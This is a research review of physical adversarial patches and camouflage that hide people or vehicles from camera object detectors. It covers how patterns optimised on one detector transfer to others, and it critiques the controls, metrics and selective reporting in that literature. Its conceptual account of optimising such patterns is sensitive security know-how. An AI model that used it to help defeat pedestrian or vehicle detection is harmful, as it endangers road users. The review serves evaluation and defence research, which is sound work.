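# Transfer of physical adversarial attacks between perception models

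## How an attack is built on one model and tried on another

A physical adversarial attack is an object, usually a printed patch, an altered road sign or a painted vehicle, with a pattern computed to make a camera-based model err. The model may fail to detect a pedestrian carrying the pattern, or may read a stop sign as a speed limit. To compute such a pattern directly, an attacker needs the model's parameters, which outsiders do not have for a commercial car or a surveillance product. Attackers therefore usually compute the pattern on a model whose parameters they do have, called the surrogate, and hope that it also fools the model they want to attack, called the target. The effect that carries over from surrogate to target is called transfer. Part of the effect is usually lost, and published experiments differ considerably in whether a reader can tell where the loss occurred.

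### Detectors, patches and attackers

Most of the research concerns object detectors, which take an image and return a list of boxes, each with a class label and a confidence score. Many also compute an objectness score. *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines this as a score for whether a box contains any object at all.

Wu, Lim and colleagues (2019) explain in *Making an Invisibility Cloak* that detectors are harder to fool than classifiers, which give one answer per image. A detector evaluates candidate boxes across the whole image, and hundreds or thousands of them may overlap a single person. A two-stage detector such as Faster R-CNN selects candidates by objectness and then classifies their contents, while a one-stage detector such as YOLOv2 does both at once. Non-maximum suppression then keeps the most confident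 box and deletes the others that overlap it. If an attack lowers the score of only one candidate, a neighbouring box remains and the detector still finds the person, so a pattern that hides someone has to lower the scores of all the candidates that overlap them.

An attacker may want to hide an object from the detector, make the detector report an object that does not exist, or make it put the wrong label on a real one. The pattern comes in two main forms. A patch is flat, and the attacker sticks it on or near an object. Camouflage is a texture that covers the surface of a three-dimensional object, usually a vehicle, so it has to work from the side and back as well as the front.

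An attack is white-box if the attacker has the target model's parameters and gradients, and black-box if the attacker has neither. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the parameters. Some black-box attackers can query the target repeatedly and adjust the pattern based on its outputs. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* that this takes many queries and is likely to be detected. A transfer attack avoids these queries because the attacker develops the pattern entirely on the surrogate beforehand.

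### The optimisation

With a surrogate f_s in hand, the attacker looks for the pattern p that solves

$$p^{*}=\arg\min_{p}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,t}\big[\,L\big(f_s(A(x,p,t))\big)\,\big]$$

Here x is a photograph, and A(x, p, t) is the same photograph with the pattern p applied under viewing conditions t, which include viewpoint, scale and lighting. The loss L gets smaller as the surrogate's output approaches the error the attacker wants. The expectation averages over many photographs and draws of t, so the result is one pattern for all of them.

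A hiding attack minimises a loss computed from the detection scores. Wu and colleagues sum max(S_i + 1, 0)² over all candidate boxes i, where S_i is the box's score. Boxes that score below −1 add nothing, so the optimisation targets only those that score higher. Bayer, Münch and colleagues (2024), in *Network transferability of adversarial patches in real-time object detection*, use a simpler loss, the single highest score in the image. Both methods use gradient descent, as in training, but update the patch's pixels while the model's weights stay fixed. Wu and colleagues drew batches from 10,000 photographs of people, pasted a randomly shifted, rotated and relit copy of the patch onto every person the detector found, and updated the patch to lower the scores. They also added a small penalty for abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. Other attackers add a term that favours printable colours.

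The averaging over t is called expectation over transformation and comes from *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* by Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017). Earlier adversarial images often stopped working when the angle or the light changed. Athalye and colleagues included such changes in the optimisation, drawing new ones at each step. For solid objects, they treated the rendering of a textured shape as one of the transformations. Once the pose is fixed, each pixel of the rendered image is a weighted sum of texture pixels plus a constant, so the gradient passes through the renderer back to the texture, which makes it possible to optimise camouflage. They 3D-printed a turtle with a texture optimised to make an image classifier output "rifle". Of 100 photographs taken from varied viewpoints, the classifier labelled 82 as a rifle, gave 16 some other wrong label, and labelled 2 correctly.

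That test was white-box, on the same classifier used for the optimisation. Athalye and colleagues also acknowledge that the simulated distribution of t only approximates the real one, which nobody can model perfectly. More simulation does not always help. When Wu and colleagues added simulated crumpling of fabric, the resulting patch did worse than the plain version even on real shirts, probably because the transformation made the optimisation harder.

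The formula does not include the target model, f_t. The attacker freezes p and then presents it to f_t. Averaging over t prepares the pattern for a different camera angle, but not for a different model. Whether the pattern works on f_t depends on how far a change that lowers the loss of f_s also lowers the loss of f_t. Researchers gauge this by how similar the two models' gradients are.

### Four test cells

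An attack can therefore lose its effect when it moves from the digital image to the physical object, or from the surrogate to the target. In a digital test, A is software that pastes or renders the pattern. In a physical test, a printer, daylight and a camera replace A, and they may not match it.

An attack can be much less successful in physical conditions than in digital ones, even when the model stays the same. For *REAP* (2023), Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues built a benchmark of 14,651 road signs in real street photographs and estimated how a sticker would look on each sign at that angle and in that light. They attacked each detector white-box. Against Faster R-CNN, a ten-inch-square patch had a success rate of 73% when they made and tested it on a clean synthetic sign pasted over random backgrounds, but 39% under the realistic rendering. Against YOLOF, a one-stage detector, the rates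 were 89% and 39%. Lighting mattered more than geometry. Without the lighting adjustment, the success rate against YOLOF under realistic rendering rose by 23 points. These stickers are still simulated, so printing and photographing real ones could reduce success further.

Wu and colleagues used "paper dolls" to study why patches work less well in the physical world than in digital images. They printed photographs of people, put small printed patches on them and photographed them again. The dolls fooled YOLOv2 only slightly more often than life-size posters did, although the printouts were faithful copies of the digital images. Wu and colleagues concluded that most of the loss arises in the imaging process, from effects such as the camera's processing, pixelation and compression.

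To separate the effectiveness an attack loses in the physical world from what it loses on a different model, an experimenter needs to test it digitally and physically, both on the model used to build it and on another. Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2019) report all four measurements in *APRICOT*. They optimised 60 patches on three detectors to make each detector report an object that was not there, such as an apple or a suitcase. Twenty volunteers then took 1,011 photographs of the printed patches in public places. The attack counted as a success if the detector drew a box of the intended class over the patch with confidence above 0.30.

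| Patch optimised on | Tested on | Digital | Physical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | Faster R-CNN (same model) | 50% | 17% |
| Faster R-CNN | RetinaNet (different model) | 37% | 5% |
| RetinaNet | RetinaNet (same model) | 39% | 3% |
| RetinaNet | Faster R-CNN (different model) | 14% | 1% |

The last physical test does not show on its own whether the attack transfers. RetinaNet patches succeeded against Faster R-CNN in 1% of photographs, but the same printed patches succeeded in only 3% on RetinaNet itself, so there was hardly any effect left to transfer. With 336 photographs of RetinaNet patches, that difference is about seven pictures. In the digital column, which is more informative, the patches kept a bit over a third of their effect when the model changed. A physical black-box test can fail because the print failed, the pattern did not suit the target, or the optimisation never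 produced a working attack, and distinguishing these causes requires the other three cells.

Multiplying the other losses together also doesn't predict the fourth cell. In digital tests, the Faster R-CNN patches kept about three quarters of their effect when applied to RetinaNet. When printed, they kept about a third of their effect on Faster R-CNN itself. If the two losses were independent, roughly 12% of the photographs should have fooled RetinaNet, but 5% did. RetinaNet seems to have been hard to fool with any printed patch, since printed patches built on RetinaNet itself fooled it in less than 5% of photographs.

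*Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025) proposes optimising the pattern in the physical world from the start to avoid the digital-to-physical loss. Patches optimised this way against Faster R-CNN lowered the confidence of a range of detectors by an average of 52% in physical tests, compared with 39% for digitally made patches in digital tests. The paper presents this as better transfer, but the patches and the test conditions both changed, so the comparison cannot show which of them produced the difference.

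### AP, success rates and the transfer matrix

Digital studies mostly report average precision (AP). Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that it finds. Accepting boxes with lower confidence raises recall but usually lowers precision, and AP is the area under the precision-recall curve. A box counts as correct only if its intersection over union (IoU) with the true box reaches a threshold, usually 0.5. IoU is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. The mean of AP over classes is mAP. A successful hiding attack lowers both AP and mAP, and the size of the decrease is called the AP drop.

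Physical studies more often report an attack success rate (ASR), which is easier to picture, but they define success differently, and rates based on different definitions aren't comparable. Hingun and colleagues count only signs that the detector found before they applied the patch, and the attack succeeds if the detector then misses or mislabels the sign. Wu and colleagues require that the detector draw no box on the person, and they count a box covering less than half of the person as a partial success, in a separate class.

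The results of a transfer study fit naturally in a transfer matrix, a table of the attack's effect for every pair of surrogate and target. Bayer and colleagues used each of 28 detectors as both surrogate and target, with ten patches per surrogate. The diagonal of their matrix holds the white-box results, and the other cells hold the transfer results. The orientation varies between papers. Bayer and colleagues put the surrogates on the horizontal axis, whereas *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) puts them on the vertical axis. A reader who confuses the axes will mistake a robust target for a poor surrogate.

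Cells are comparable only if they differ in the pattern alone. Bayer and colleagues placed every patch at the centre of the person's box, at the same relative size. *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (2026) fixes the random seed for the placement and limits the patch to half the shorter side of the box, so it does not cover the person completely.

### Subtracting the effect of covering

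Any patch hides part of the object behind it, so a detector may miss a person whose chest is covered by a plain grey square. Experimenters measure this effect with a control patch, which is a grey, white or random pattern of the same size in the same place. Without the control, they overestimate transfer. Suppose a target model has an AP of 90 on clean images, 70 when people carry a grey patch, 10 with a white-box patch (one optimised on the target itself), and 50 with a patch optimised on a surrogate. Compared with clean images, the surrogate's patch lowers AP by 40 points and the white-box patch lowers it by 80, so half of the effect appears to transfer. But covering part of the person accounts for 20 points of each drop. Compared with the grey patch, the drops are 20 and 60, so a third of the effect transfers.

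The correction goes in the same direction whenever the surrogate's patch is weaker than the target's own, because subtracting the same amount from both numbers shrinks the smaller one by a larger proportion. The correction can be large in real data. Wu and colleagues tested YOLOv3 with a patch from R50-C4, a version of Faster R-CNN, and reported all four values.

| AP of the target | Hypothetical target | YOLOv3, in Wu and colleagues |
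|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 90 | 81.6 |
| Grey patch | 70 | 65.6 |
| Patch from the surrogate | 50 | 57.6 |
| Patch optimised on the target | 10 | 17.8 |
| Transfer, measured from clean | 50% | 38% |
| Transfer, measured from grey | 33% | 17% |

A piece of grey card would have caused two thirds of the 24-point drop, so the black-box attack was less successful than the full drop suggests.

The effect of a patch optimised on the target model is a convenient baseline for measuring transfer, but a patch from another model can exceed it. Wu and colleagues' patch optimised on YOLOv2 lowered the AP of R50-C4 to 21.1, while the patch optimised on R50-C4 itself lowered it only to 24.5, so by this measure more than 100% of the effect transferred.

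The choice of control also affects the measured transfer. With a random pattern instead of grey, YOLOv3 kept an AP of 70.0, which puts the transfer from R50-C4 at 24%. Grey may not be neutral, because Bayer and colleagues found that all their detectors were sensitive to one shade, the exact middle of the scale. They suspect this is a side effect of training, where engineers commonly fill the gaps around images with that shade, but they did not test the idea. A mid-grey control could therefore exaggerate the effect of covering and make transfer look worse than it is.

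A closer control matches the attack in everything except the optimisation. In *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026), the attack is a pattern of angular coloured cells, and the optimisation moves only the points that define them. The control is a random arrangement with the same colours and number of cells. When the patterns covered the clothes of computer-generated people, AP with the best palette was 0.70 for the random arrangement and 0.26 for the optimised one. When the patterns were ordinary patches on photographs, optimisation lowered AP by only 0.02 to 0.06. The paper's transfer results use the same baseline, so they show only the drop beyond what the unoptimised pattern causes. Wu and colleagues ran an even simpler check on their posters by holding the best patch upside down, which keeps every colour and shape. It performed poorly, which is fairly good evidence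 that the patch worked through something specific in its arrangement and that a busy pattern of the same kind would not have worked.

### The case against mAP

Cao and colleagues argue that the standard metric, mAP, exaggerates how well patches work. A patch may cause the detector to mark a pedestrian with several small boxes, none of which overlaps the true box by half. Each box then counts as a false alarm and the pedestrian counts as missed, so mAP falls sharply even though the detector has responded to the pedestrian. The detector may also draw a single box around the upper body, which falls below the same threshold, though a car would presumably still brake for it. ASR has the same problem wherever it uses this threshold. Cao and colleagues show example images in which mAP is close to zero but no person goes completely undetected.

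Wu and colleagues had noticed the same thing in 2019. Their printed shirts looked more effective when measured by AP than by success rate, because the detector tended to put several fragmented boxes on the people it did find. *Robustness Analysis against Adversarial Patch Attacks in Fully Unmanned Stores* (2025) also finds mAP insufficient on its own, and adds direct counts of objects that vanish or change class.

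Cao and colleagues address this with the practical attack success rate (PASR). Under PASR, a person counts as hidden only if none of the detector's boxes touches them, and an image counts as a success if it contains at least one hidden person. They tested patches made with T-SEA, an earlier method that needs only one surrogate. Patches optimised on YOLOv2 had an ASR of 73% on that model and 52% on YOLOv3, while their PASR was 67% and 36%. The drop is larger under PASR, which suggests that some of the apparent transfer was only fragmented or shrunken boxes.

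PASR has a strict test for whether a pedestrian is hidden, but it counts an image as a success if even one pedestrian in a group passes, and for some pairs of models it is higher than ASR. In a crowd it can also undercount successes, because a pedestrian does not count as hidden if a box around someone else overlaps them. Despite these flaws, the criticism of mAP still holds, because a drop in mAP shows that the detector's output got worse but does not by itself show that any pedestrian went undetected, let alone that a vehicle failed to stop.

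### Stronger or more transferable

A new way of making patches improves transfer as such only if it helps on unseen targets by more than its general gain in strength explains. Many papers show that a new method lowers the AP of unseen targets further than older methods did and describe this as better transfer, but the new attack may simply be stronger. Suppose that, after subtracting the drop caused by merely covering part of the object, an old method lowers the surrogate's AP by 40 points and a target's by 20, while a new method lowers them by 60 and 30. Half of the effect carries over in both cases, so the new attack is stronger but does not transfer better. If the new method had lowered the surrogate's AP by 40 and the target's by 30, a larger share of the effect would have carried over. An attacker benefits either way, but the difference matters for understanding why attacks carry over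 and whether the gain would hold for another model.

Cao and colleagues' comparison of their method, P3A, with T-SEA illustrates this test. They used each of eight detectors in turn as the surrogate. With YOLOv2 as the surrogate, P3A's PASR was 4 points higher than T-SEA's on YOLOv2 and an average of 10 points higher on the seven unseen detectors, more than the gain on the surrogate would suggest. With YOLOv4-tiny as the surrogate, P3A gained 18 points on the surrogate and an average of 12 on the others, which a stronger attack adequately explains.

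Such comparisons can mislead when a patch already hides nearly everyone from the surrogate. A stronger attack can't score much higher there, so its extra strength appears only on the targets, where it looks like better transfer. An experimenter can guard against this by weakening the stronger attack, for example with a smaller patch, until both do equally well on the surrogate, and then comparing them on the targets. The result can also depend on the metric. With YOLOv3-tiny as the surrogate, P3A lost about 5 points of PASR on the surrogate and gained an average of 7 on the unseen detectors, a clear sign of better transfer. Measured by ASR, the same patches gained nearly as much on the surrogate (7 points) as on the other detectors (8 points).

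## Measured transfer between camera object detectors

Several groups have measured how well an attack optimised on one detector works on others, mostly by pasting patches into digital images. Some patches work as well on an unfamiliar detector as a patch optimised on that detector, while others have hardly more effect than a piece of grey card. How well a patch transfers depends a lot on which detector served as the surrogate.

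### Results from 2019 and 2020

Wu and colleagues optimised patches on four detectors to hide people, and tested each patch on all four. Two of the detectors are versions of Faster R-CNN: R50-C4, which proposes boxes from image features at a single resolution, and R50-FPN, which uses several resolutions. The other two are the one-stage detectors YOLOv2 and YOLOv3. All four were trained on COCO, a public collection of about 123,000 everyday photographs. The table shows how many more points each patch lowered each target's AP than a plain grey patch did.

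| Patch optimised on | R50-C4 | R50-FPN | YOLOv2 | YOLOv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R50-C4 | 21.4 | 18.6 | 10.1 | 8.0 |
| R50-FPN | 25.0 | 26.5 | 25.4 | 25.4 |
| YOLOv2 | 24.8 | 28.5 | 37.3 | 47.5 |
| YOLOv3 | 17.6 | 18.5 | 28.0 | 47.8 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that YOLO patches transfer well to Faster R-CNN but that Faster R-CNN patches are not very effective against YOLO. The R50-C4 patch fits that description, but the R50-FPN patch lowered every target's score by about 25 points. It looks weak against YOLOv3 only because each YOLO patch lowered that detector's score by 48 points. Part of the apparent asymmetry between the two families is therefore due to how well YOLO patches work against YOLO detectors.

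They also retrained the detectors from scratch to test whether a patch depends on one particular set of weights. In most cases it did not. The R50-C4 patch left both the original and the retrained R50-C4 with an AP of 24.5. The YOLOv3 patch is an exception, which they do not discuss. Its advantage over grey was 48 points on the original YOLOv3 and 21 on the retrained one. The YOLOv2 patch did better on the retrained YOLOv3, with an advantage of 32 points. Evidently, one patch can lose more when moved to a retrained copy of the same architecture than another loses when moved to a different architecture.

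Patches optimised on COCO photographs also worked on two other datasets, Pascal VOC and INRIA Person, and on detectors trained on VOC instead of COCO. The evidence for transfer between object classes is weaker. A patch optimised to hide people lowered the AP for aeroplanes from 77.5 to 2.0, but a plain grey patch lowered it to 3.0. A patch optimised to hide horses was less effective than the grey patch, leaving their AP at 27.9 compared with 22.7 for grey.

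The physical tests gave different results. Wu and colleagues printed posters and photographed people holding them at 15 locations. R50-FPN was the most robust detector and lost only a little AP, although in digital images the YOLOv2 patch had lowered its AP by 28 points more than a grey patch did. FCOS, a one-stage detector that was not used as a surrogate, was the most vulnerable. It became quite robust when the patterns were on sweatshirts instead of posters, possibly because the shirts looked more like the clothing in its training photographs. The best shirts hid their wearer from YOLOv2 about half the time but did not transfer well to other detectors. A poster optimised on INRIA photographs instead of COCO also worked well against YOLOv2 but less well against other detectors, so the images used for optimisation matter as well as the surrogate's architecture.

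In *Synthesizing Unrestricted False Positive Adversarial Objects Using Generative Models*, Kotuliak, Schönborn and Dan (2020) ran an early transfer test of attacks that make a detector report something that is not there. They searched the outputs of an image generator trained on logos for logos that a traffic-sign detector would report as a sign. The detectors were two Faster R-CNNs, one built on ResNet-101 and one on Inception v2, and SSD MobileNet, a small, fast one-stage detector. They also printed nine logos, three found using each detector, and photographed each logo from six positions. In the table, a photograph counts as a success if the detector reported the intended kind of sign with at least 50% confidence.

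| Logo optimised on | Tested on | Digital | Printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | Inception v2 | 64% | 15 of 18 |
| ResNet-101 | SSD MobileNet | 17% | 0 of 18 |
| Inception v2 | ResNet-101 | 51% | 15 of 18 |
| Inception v2 | SSD MobileNet | 28% | 6 of 18 |
| SSD MobileNet | ResNet-101 | 21% | 7 of 18 |
| SSD MobileNet | Inception v2 | 39% | 9 of 18 |

Transfer was high between the two Faster R-CNNs, which share much of their design, both digitally and in print. The results for SSD MobileNet are harder to interpret because it detects real signs much less reliably than the others (an mAP of 62, against 91 and 95) and may miss fake signs for the same reason. It was also a poor surrogate. The search produced a working logo in only 5% of attempts, compared with 67% and 76% for the Faster R-CNNs, and the digital percentages in its rows are consistent with a sample of 28 logos. The printed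 logos made with it fooled SSD MobileNet in 5 of 18 photographs and fooled each Faster R-CNN in more. As a control, Kotuliak and colleagues printed two ordinary logos, and no detector reported a sign from any position.

### Twenty-eight detectors as surrogates and targets

With four detectors, it is hard to tell whether a patch transfers well because of its surrogate's architecture, its size or chance. Bayer and colleagues optimised 280 patches on 28 real-time detectors from YOLOv7, v8, v9 and v10, YOLO-NAS, and RT-DETR, the only one outside the YOLO line. RT-DETR is a transformer, a type of network that relates every part of an image to every other, whereas older convolutional networks build up from small neighbourhoods. They optimised every patch to hide people in INRIA Person, a set of pedestrian photographs, and tested it on that dataset's test images and on COCO images containing people.

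Larger networks usually produced patches that transferred better than smaller networks in the same family did, though there were exceptions, such as YOLOv7-e6e. The best surrogates were the larger YOLOv9 and YOLOv10 models, which were also among the hardest to fool with patches from other families. Patches from YOLO-NAS, RT-DETR and the two small YOLOv8 models transferred much worse than the rest on both datasets. Colour does not seem to explain the poor transfer, because Bayer and colleagues found that the patches from one small YOLOv8 model had a colour distribution quite similar to that of all 280 patches.

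The published heatmaps show that large surrogates have an advantage, but not its exact size. The colours show the drop in detection performance from clean images, and separate columns give the effect of grey and noise patches. Noise had a negligible effect on INRIA Person and a much larger one on COCO, so the patches probably cause some of the generally larger drops on COCO just by covering part of the image.

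The experiment was also entirely digital: software pasted in every patch, scaled to three quarters of the shorter side of the person's box, and none was printed or photographed. A surrogate that ranks high digitally could rank lower in print if its patches rely on fine detail that a printer or camera loses. Printing changed which targets looked vulnerable to Wu and colleagues' posters, and it might also change how surrogates rank.

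The size of the target model also affects the measurement. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* tests its patterns on YOLO models of several sizes, and the smallest and largest models of a family differ by about 20 points of AP on the unoptimised control pattern. Comparing small and large models by their drop in AP from clean images would therefore mix the attack's effect with a difference in how well the models detect objects covered by any pattern.

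### Easy targets that make poor surrogates

Attacks can transfer better from one detector to another than in the reverse direction. A target detector only has to respond to a finished pattern, while a surrogate has to supply gradients that lead the optimisation to an effective one. A detector may therefore be easily fooled by patterns optimised on other detectors and still be a poor surrogate.

YOLO-NAS is the clearest case of a detector whose patches may transfer badly because they are weak to begin with. Bayer and colleagues found that patches from almost every other family lowered its mAP more than patches optimised on YOLO-NAS itself. The exceptions were patches from RT-DETR and the two small YOLOv8 models, which were also poor surrogates. An attacker with full access to YOLO-NAS should have had the advantage, so the optimisation must have missed patterns that would have worked better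 on it. The bad transfer may therefore have little to do with any difference between YOLO-NAS and its targets. Much the same is true of RT-DETR, although it resisted patches from YOLOv7 and YOLOv8 better than YOLO-NAS did.

Bayer and colleagues used the same optimiser, learning rate and number of passes for every detector, and nearly the same loss. This makes the comparison fair in one sense, but the settings may have suited some detectors badly. An attacker who tuned the optimisation for YOLO-NAS might find it a much better surrogate. In their summary, Bayer and colleagues also describe YOLO-NAS as robust against the patches, which is hard to reconcile with their finding that so many patches optimised on other detectors beat its own.

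Newer measurements do not agree on which architectures make good surrogates. *AdvSerial* (2026), which attacks pedestrian detectors mounted on roadside infrastructure, reports success rates for three YOLO versions, Faster R-CNN and Deformable DETR, a transformer:

| Direction | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| YOLOv5 to YOLOv2 | 87% |
| YOLO models to Faster R-CNN | 4% to 30% |
| YOLO models to Deformable DETR | 16% to 62% |
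| Deformable DETR to YOLO models | 74% to 75% |

In this paper the transformer is an excellent surrogate, but RT-DETR was among the worst in Bayer and colleagues' test. YOLO patches do poorly here against Faster R-CNN, but Wu and colleagues' YOLOv2 patch worked better against both Faster R-CNNs than the patches trained on those detectors. The studies used different YOLO versions, losses, training images and metrics. The choice of metric could matter a lot, given how much fragmented boxes can lower AP. The paper attributes its asymmetry to patches exploiting biases specific to each family of detectors. That may be right, but a matrix of success rates cannot show it, since weakly optimised patches for one family would produce the same pattern.

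A detector's vulnerability to white-box attacks does not predict its vulnerability to transferred ones. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) built a dataset of 94 patches from 13 attacks on 11 detectors to test defences. With no defence, white-box hiding patches left Deformable DETR with an average AP of 4.6, the lowest of the eleven, and YOLOv7 with 65.1, the highest. Yet in *AdvSerial*, patches trained on YOLO hid at most 62% of people from Deformable DETR.

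The dataset contributes little direct evidence on transfer because its attacks are white-box, a design meant to give defences the worst case. However, it stores the attacked images, 1,000 for each patch, so anyone could build a large transfer matrix by running the other ten detectors on them. The supplement to *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* gives cross-detector scores for one patch, which makes detectors report a person in an empty scene, so a higher AP means a more successful attack. The patch was made on YOLOv2, where it scored 35.4. It scored 23.4 on YOLOv3, 12.9 on YOLOv4, 10.6 on Faster R-CNN, 3.0 on SSD and 1.8 on Mask R-CNN. The score fell with each later YOLO version, but it also differed about sixfold between Faster R-CNN and Mask R-CNN, which are closely related. Scores for one patch can't show whether another patch made on YOLOv2 would give the same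 order.

### A patch that failed in print and a camouflage that seems to work everywhere

Two recent studies appear to disagree about how well attacks transfer between detectors. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (Bagley, Meakin et al., 2025) reports good digital transfer to some detectors but describes its physical transfer results as too weak to publish. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (Fang, Gong et al., 2026) reports that its camouflage lowers the AP of every unseen detector by at least 47 points, and concludes that the camouflage generalises across architectures.

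Bagley and colleagues wanted patches that still work when a camera sees them from far away. Shrinking an image blends neighbouring pixels and wipes out fine patterns, so they grouped the patch's pixels into patches of uniform colour, called superpixels, and let the optimisation move the boundaries as well as the colours. YOLOv2 was the only surrogate. They measured AP against each detector's own output on clean images, which puts every clean score at 100, and tested a patch of random pixels on every target. These are the results for one of their two superpixel patches:

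| Target | Random patch | Superpixel patch | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 (surrogate) | 92.2 | 22.2 | 70.0 |
| YOLOv5n (smallest) | 91.9 | 27.5 | 64.4 |
| YOLOv5s | 93.8 | 37.7 | 56.0 |
| YOLOv5m | 96.7 | 62.4 | 34.3 |
| YOLOv5l | 86.5 | 67.7 | 18.8 |
| YOLOv5x (largest) | 88.4 | 78.3 | 10.1 |
| Faster R-CNN | 94.5 | 68.9 | 25.7 |
| DETR (transformer) | 77.7 | 48.9 | 28.8 |

The target model's size mattered more than its family. The smallest YOLOv5 lost nearly as much as the surrogate did, while the largest lost less than Faster R-CNN or the transformer.

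The random-pixel control also changes the ranking. Bagley and colleagues describe transfer to DETR as moderate and to Faster R-CNN as among the weakest, with drops of 51 and 31 points from clean images. But random pixels alone caused drops of 22 points for DETR and 5 for Faster R-CNN, so the optimised patch added 29 and 26 points, which are nearly the same. Few studies run a separate control for every target model. Another that does is *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (2026), which attacks models that label each pixel of an aerial image.

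For the physical tests, Bagley and colleagues showed the patches on a screen in front of life-size cardboard figures, 2 to 9 metres away and from a range of angles. A screen lets the experimenter swap patches without moving anything else. The superpixel patches mostly suppressed detection more than an older patch did, but the effect was erratic and tended to weaken with distance. They also ran the physical test on unseen detectors, but write only that the results were "not good enough to be reported".

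Fang and colleagues trained an image generator to repaint the vehicle in a photograph so that a detector fails to find it and it resembles its surroundings or something typical of the scene, such as grass or water. The surrogate was either Faster R-CNN or ViTDet, a transformer-based detector. The smallest drop on an unseen detector was for camouflage trained against ViTDet and tested on Faster R-CNN, whose AP (at an IoU threshold of 0.5) fell from 85.6 to 38.5 on COCO photographs. The other drops were between 51 and 58 points on COCO and between 59 and 87 on aerial photographs.

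A car that looks like grass is harder to detect even without an adversarial pattern, so the proper control is a car repainted in the same style without optimising against a detector. Fang and colleagues tested this control for Faster R-CNN and ViTDet. On COCO, style alone lowered the AP of Faster R-CNN to about 66, averaged over the two styles. Roughly 19 points of the 47-point drop under transferred camouflage therefore come from the style and 28 from the adversarial pattern. Camouflage optimised on Faster R-CNN lowered AP to 15.8, so about 55% of the adversarial effect transferred, which is still a strong result. Fang and colleagues give no style-only scores for YOLOv5 and YOLOv8, so style could account for a larger or smaller share of the drops for those detectors.

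The generator also makes a new edit for each photograph and can change the whole visible surface of the vehicle, whereas a patch is one fixed pattern that has to work on every person. As Fang and colleagues acknowledge, their method does not model three-dimensional shape, materials or changes of viewpoint, so its edits do not yet provide a paint design that would work on a real car from other angles.

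In their physical test, they projected the camouflage onto small 3D-printed models in near darkness, and all 15 test images counted as successes. A detection counted only if its confidence exceeded 0.948 for the aerial images or 0.806 for COCO, so a car detected with a confidence of 0.7 would have counted as hidden. More importantly for transfer, they tested only Faster R-CNN, the model they had attacked.

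| | Superpixel patch | Image-edited camouflage |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern | One patch for all images | A new edit for each image |
| Object | People | Vehicles |
| Surrogate | YOLOv2 | Faster R-CNN or ViTDet |
| Unseen detectors | Five sizes of YOLOv5, Faster R-CNN, DETR | Faster R-CNN or ViTDet (whichever was not the surrogate), YOLOv5, YOLOv8 |
| Control | Random patch on every target | Style-only edit on two of the four |
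| Digital AP drop on unseen detectors | 22 to 73 points from clean | 47 to 87 points from clean |
| Physical test on the surrogate | Screen and cardboard figures | Projector and printed models, 15 images |
| Physical test on unseen detectors | Run, but no figures published | None |

The two studies therefore do not contradict each other. The camouflage transfers better in digital tests, as one might expect of an attack that can repaint the whole object and adapt to each image. Bagley and colleagues ran the harder test, physical transfer, and got poor results. Fang and colleagues did not run that test, but a reader who compared only the abstracts would think the newer method had solved the problem.

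### What unreported failures do to the evidence

Bagley and colleagues were unusually candid in reporting their physical transfer test. Only one sentence mentions it, and without that sentence nobody outside the group would have known about the test. Other groups have presumably run such tests without reporting them, but how many is unknown.

Leaving out low results can greatly inflate a reader's estimate of transfer. Suppose ten groups each print a patch and test it on an unseen detector. Seven find a success rate of 2% and three find 30%. If the seven leave out their figures, the published average is 30%, while the average across all ten is about 10%. Pooling the published studies or waiting for more would not correct the error, because the same selection affects each new study.

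Physical transfer results are probably more prone to selective reporting than digital ones. Running another detector on stored images takes little effort, and reviewers expect a full table, so weak results tend to appear beside strong ones. Bagley and colleagues, for example, reported their poor digital result for YOLOv5x. A physical test is expensive and optional, and a paper proposing a new attack looks better without a bad result. Some papers also report digital transfer and physical success separately, as *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) does for patches optimised on two detectors. Readers may then combine the two results into a claim about physical transfer, which needs its own measurement.

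Researchers have less reason to hide a failure when the main purpose of their paper is measurement. Braunegg and colleagues reported very low physical transfer rates in *APRICOT*, and Wu and colleagues reported that their shirts did not transfer well. These results deserve somewhat more weight than their age suggests.

An unpublished failure is also weak evidence against transfer. Bagley and colleagues attribute worse transfer to losses between the digital and physical worlds, but their patches were already erratic against YOLOv2, so there may have been little effect left to transfer, as with the RetinaNet patches in *APRICOT*. Even a success rate near zero would have been useful if reported alongside the surrogate's rate under the same conditions. Failures in tests on commercial cars are even harder to interpret, because the experimenter usually cannot inspect the target to find out why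 an attack failed.

### Which differences between models are well measured

Transfer between YOLO versions has been measured most thoroughly. Besides Bayer and colleagues' 28 detectors, *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* tests its patches on 21 models from YOLOv9 to YOLOv12, with both a clean and a greyscale baseline. Nearly all of these detectors were trained on COCO, so the experiments vary the architecture but not the training images, which probably overstates transfer. Bayer and colleagues cite an earlier study of detectors with separate training sets, which suggested that attacks transfer better the more the training data overlap. A manufacturer's detector is likely to differ from a public one in both architecture and training data, and there is very little data on that combination beyond Wu and colleagues' tests with models trained on VOC.

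Many papers have measured transfer between one-stage and two-stage detectors, but their results disagree. In Wu and colleagues' matrix, the YOLOv2 patch did at least as well against both Faster R-CNNs as the patches trained on those detectors, but the YOLOv3 patch did worse. Bagley and colleagues' YOLOv2 patch kept about a third of its effect on Faster R-CNN (26 points out of 70), and YOLO patches mostly failed against Faster R-CNN in *AdvSerial*. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* claims success in both directions. A fair test of how much of this disagreement is real would run the same patches on the same targets and report both AP and success rate.

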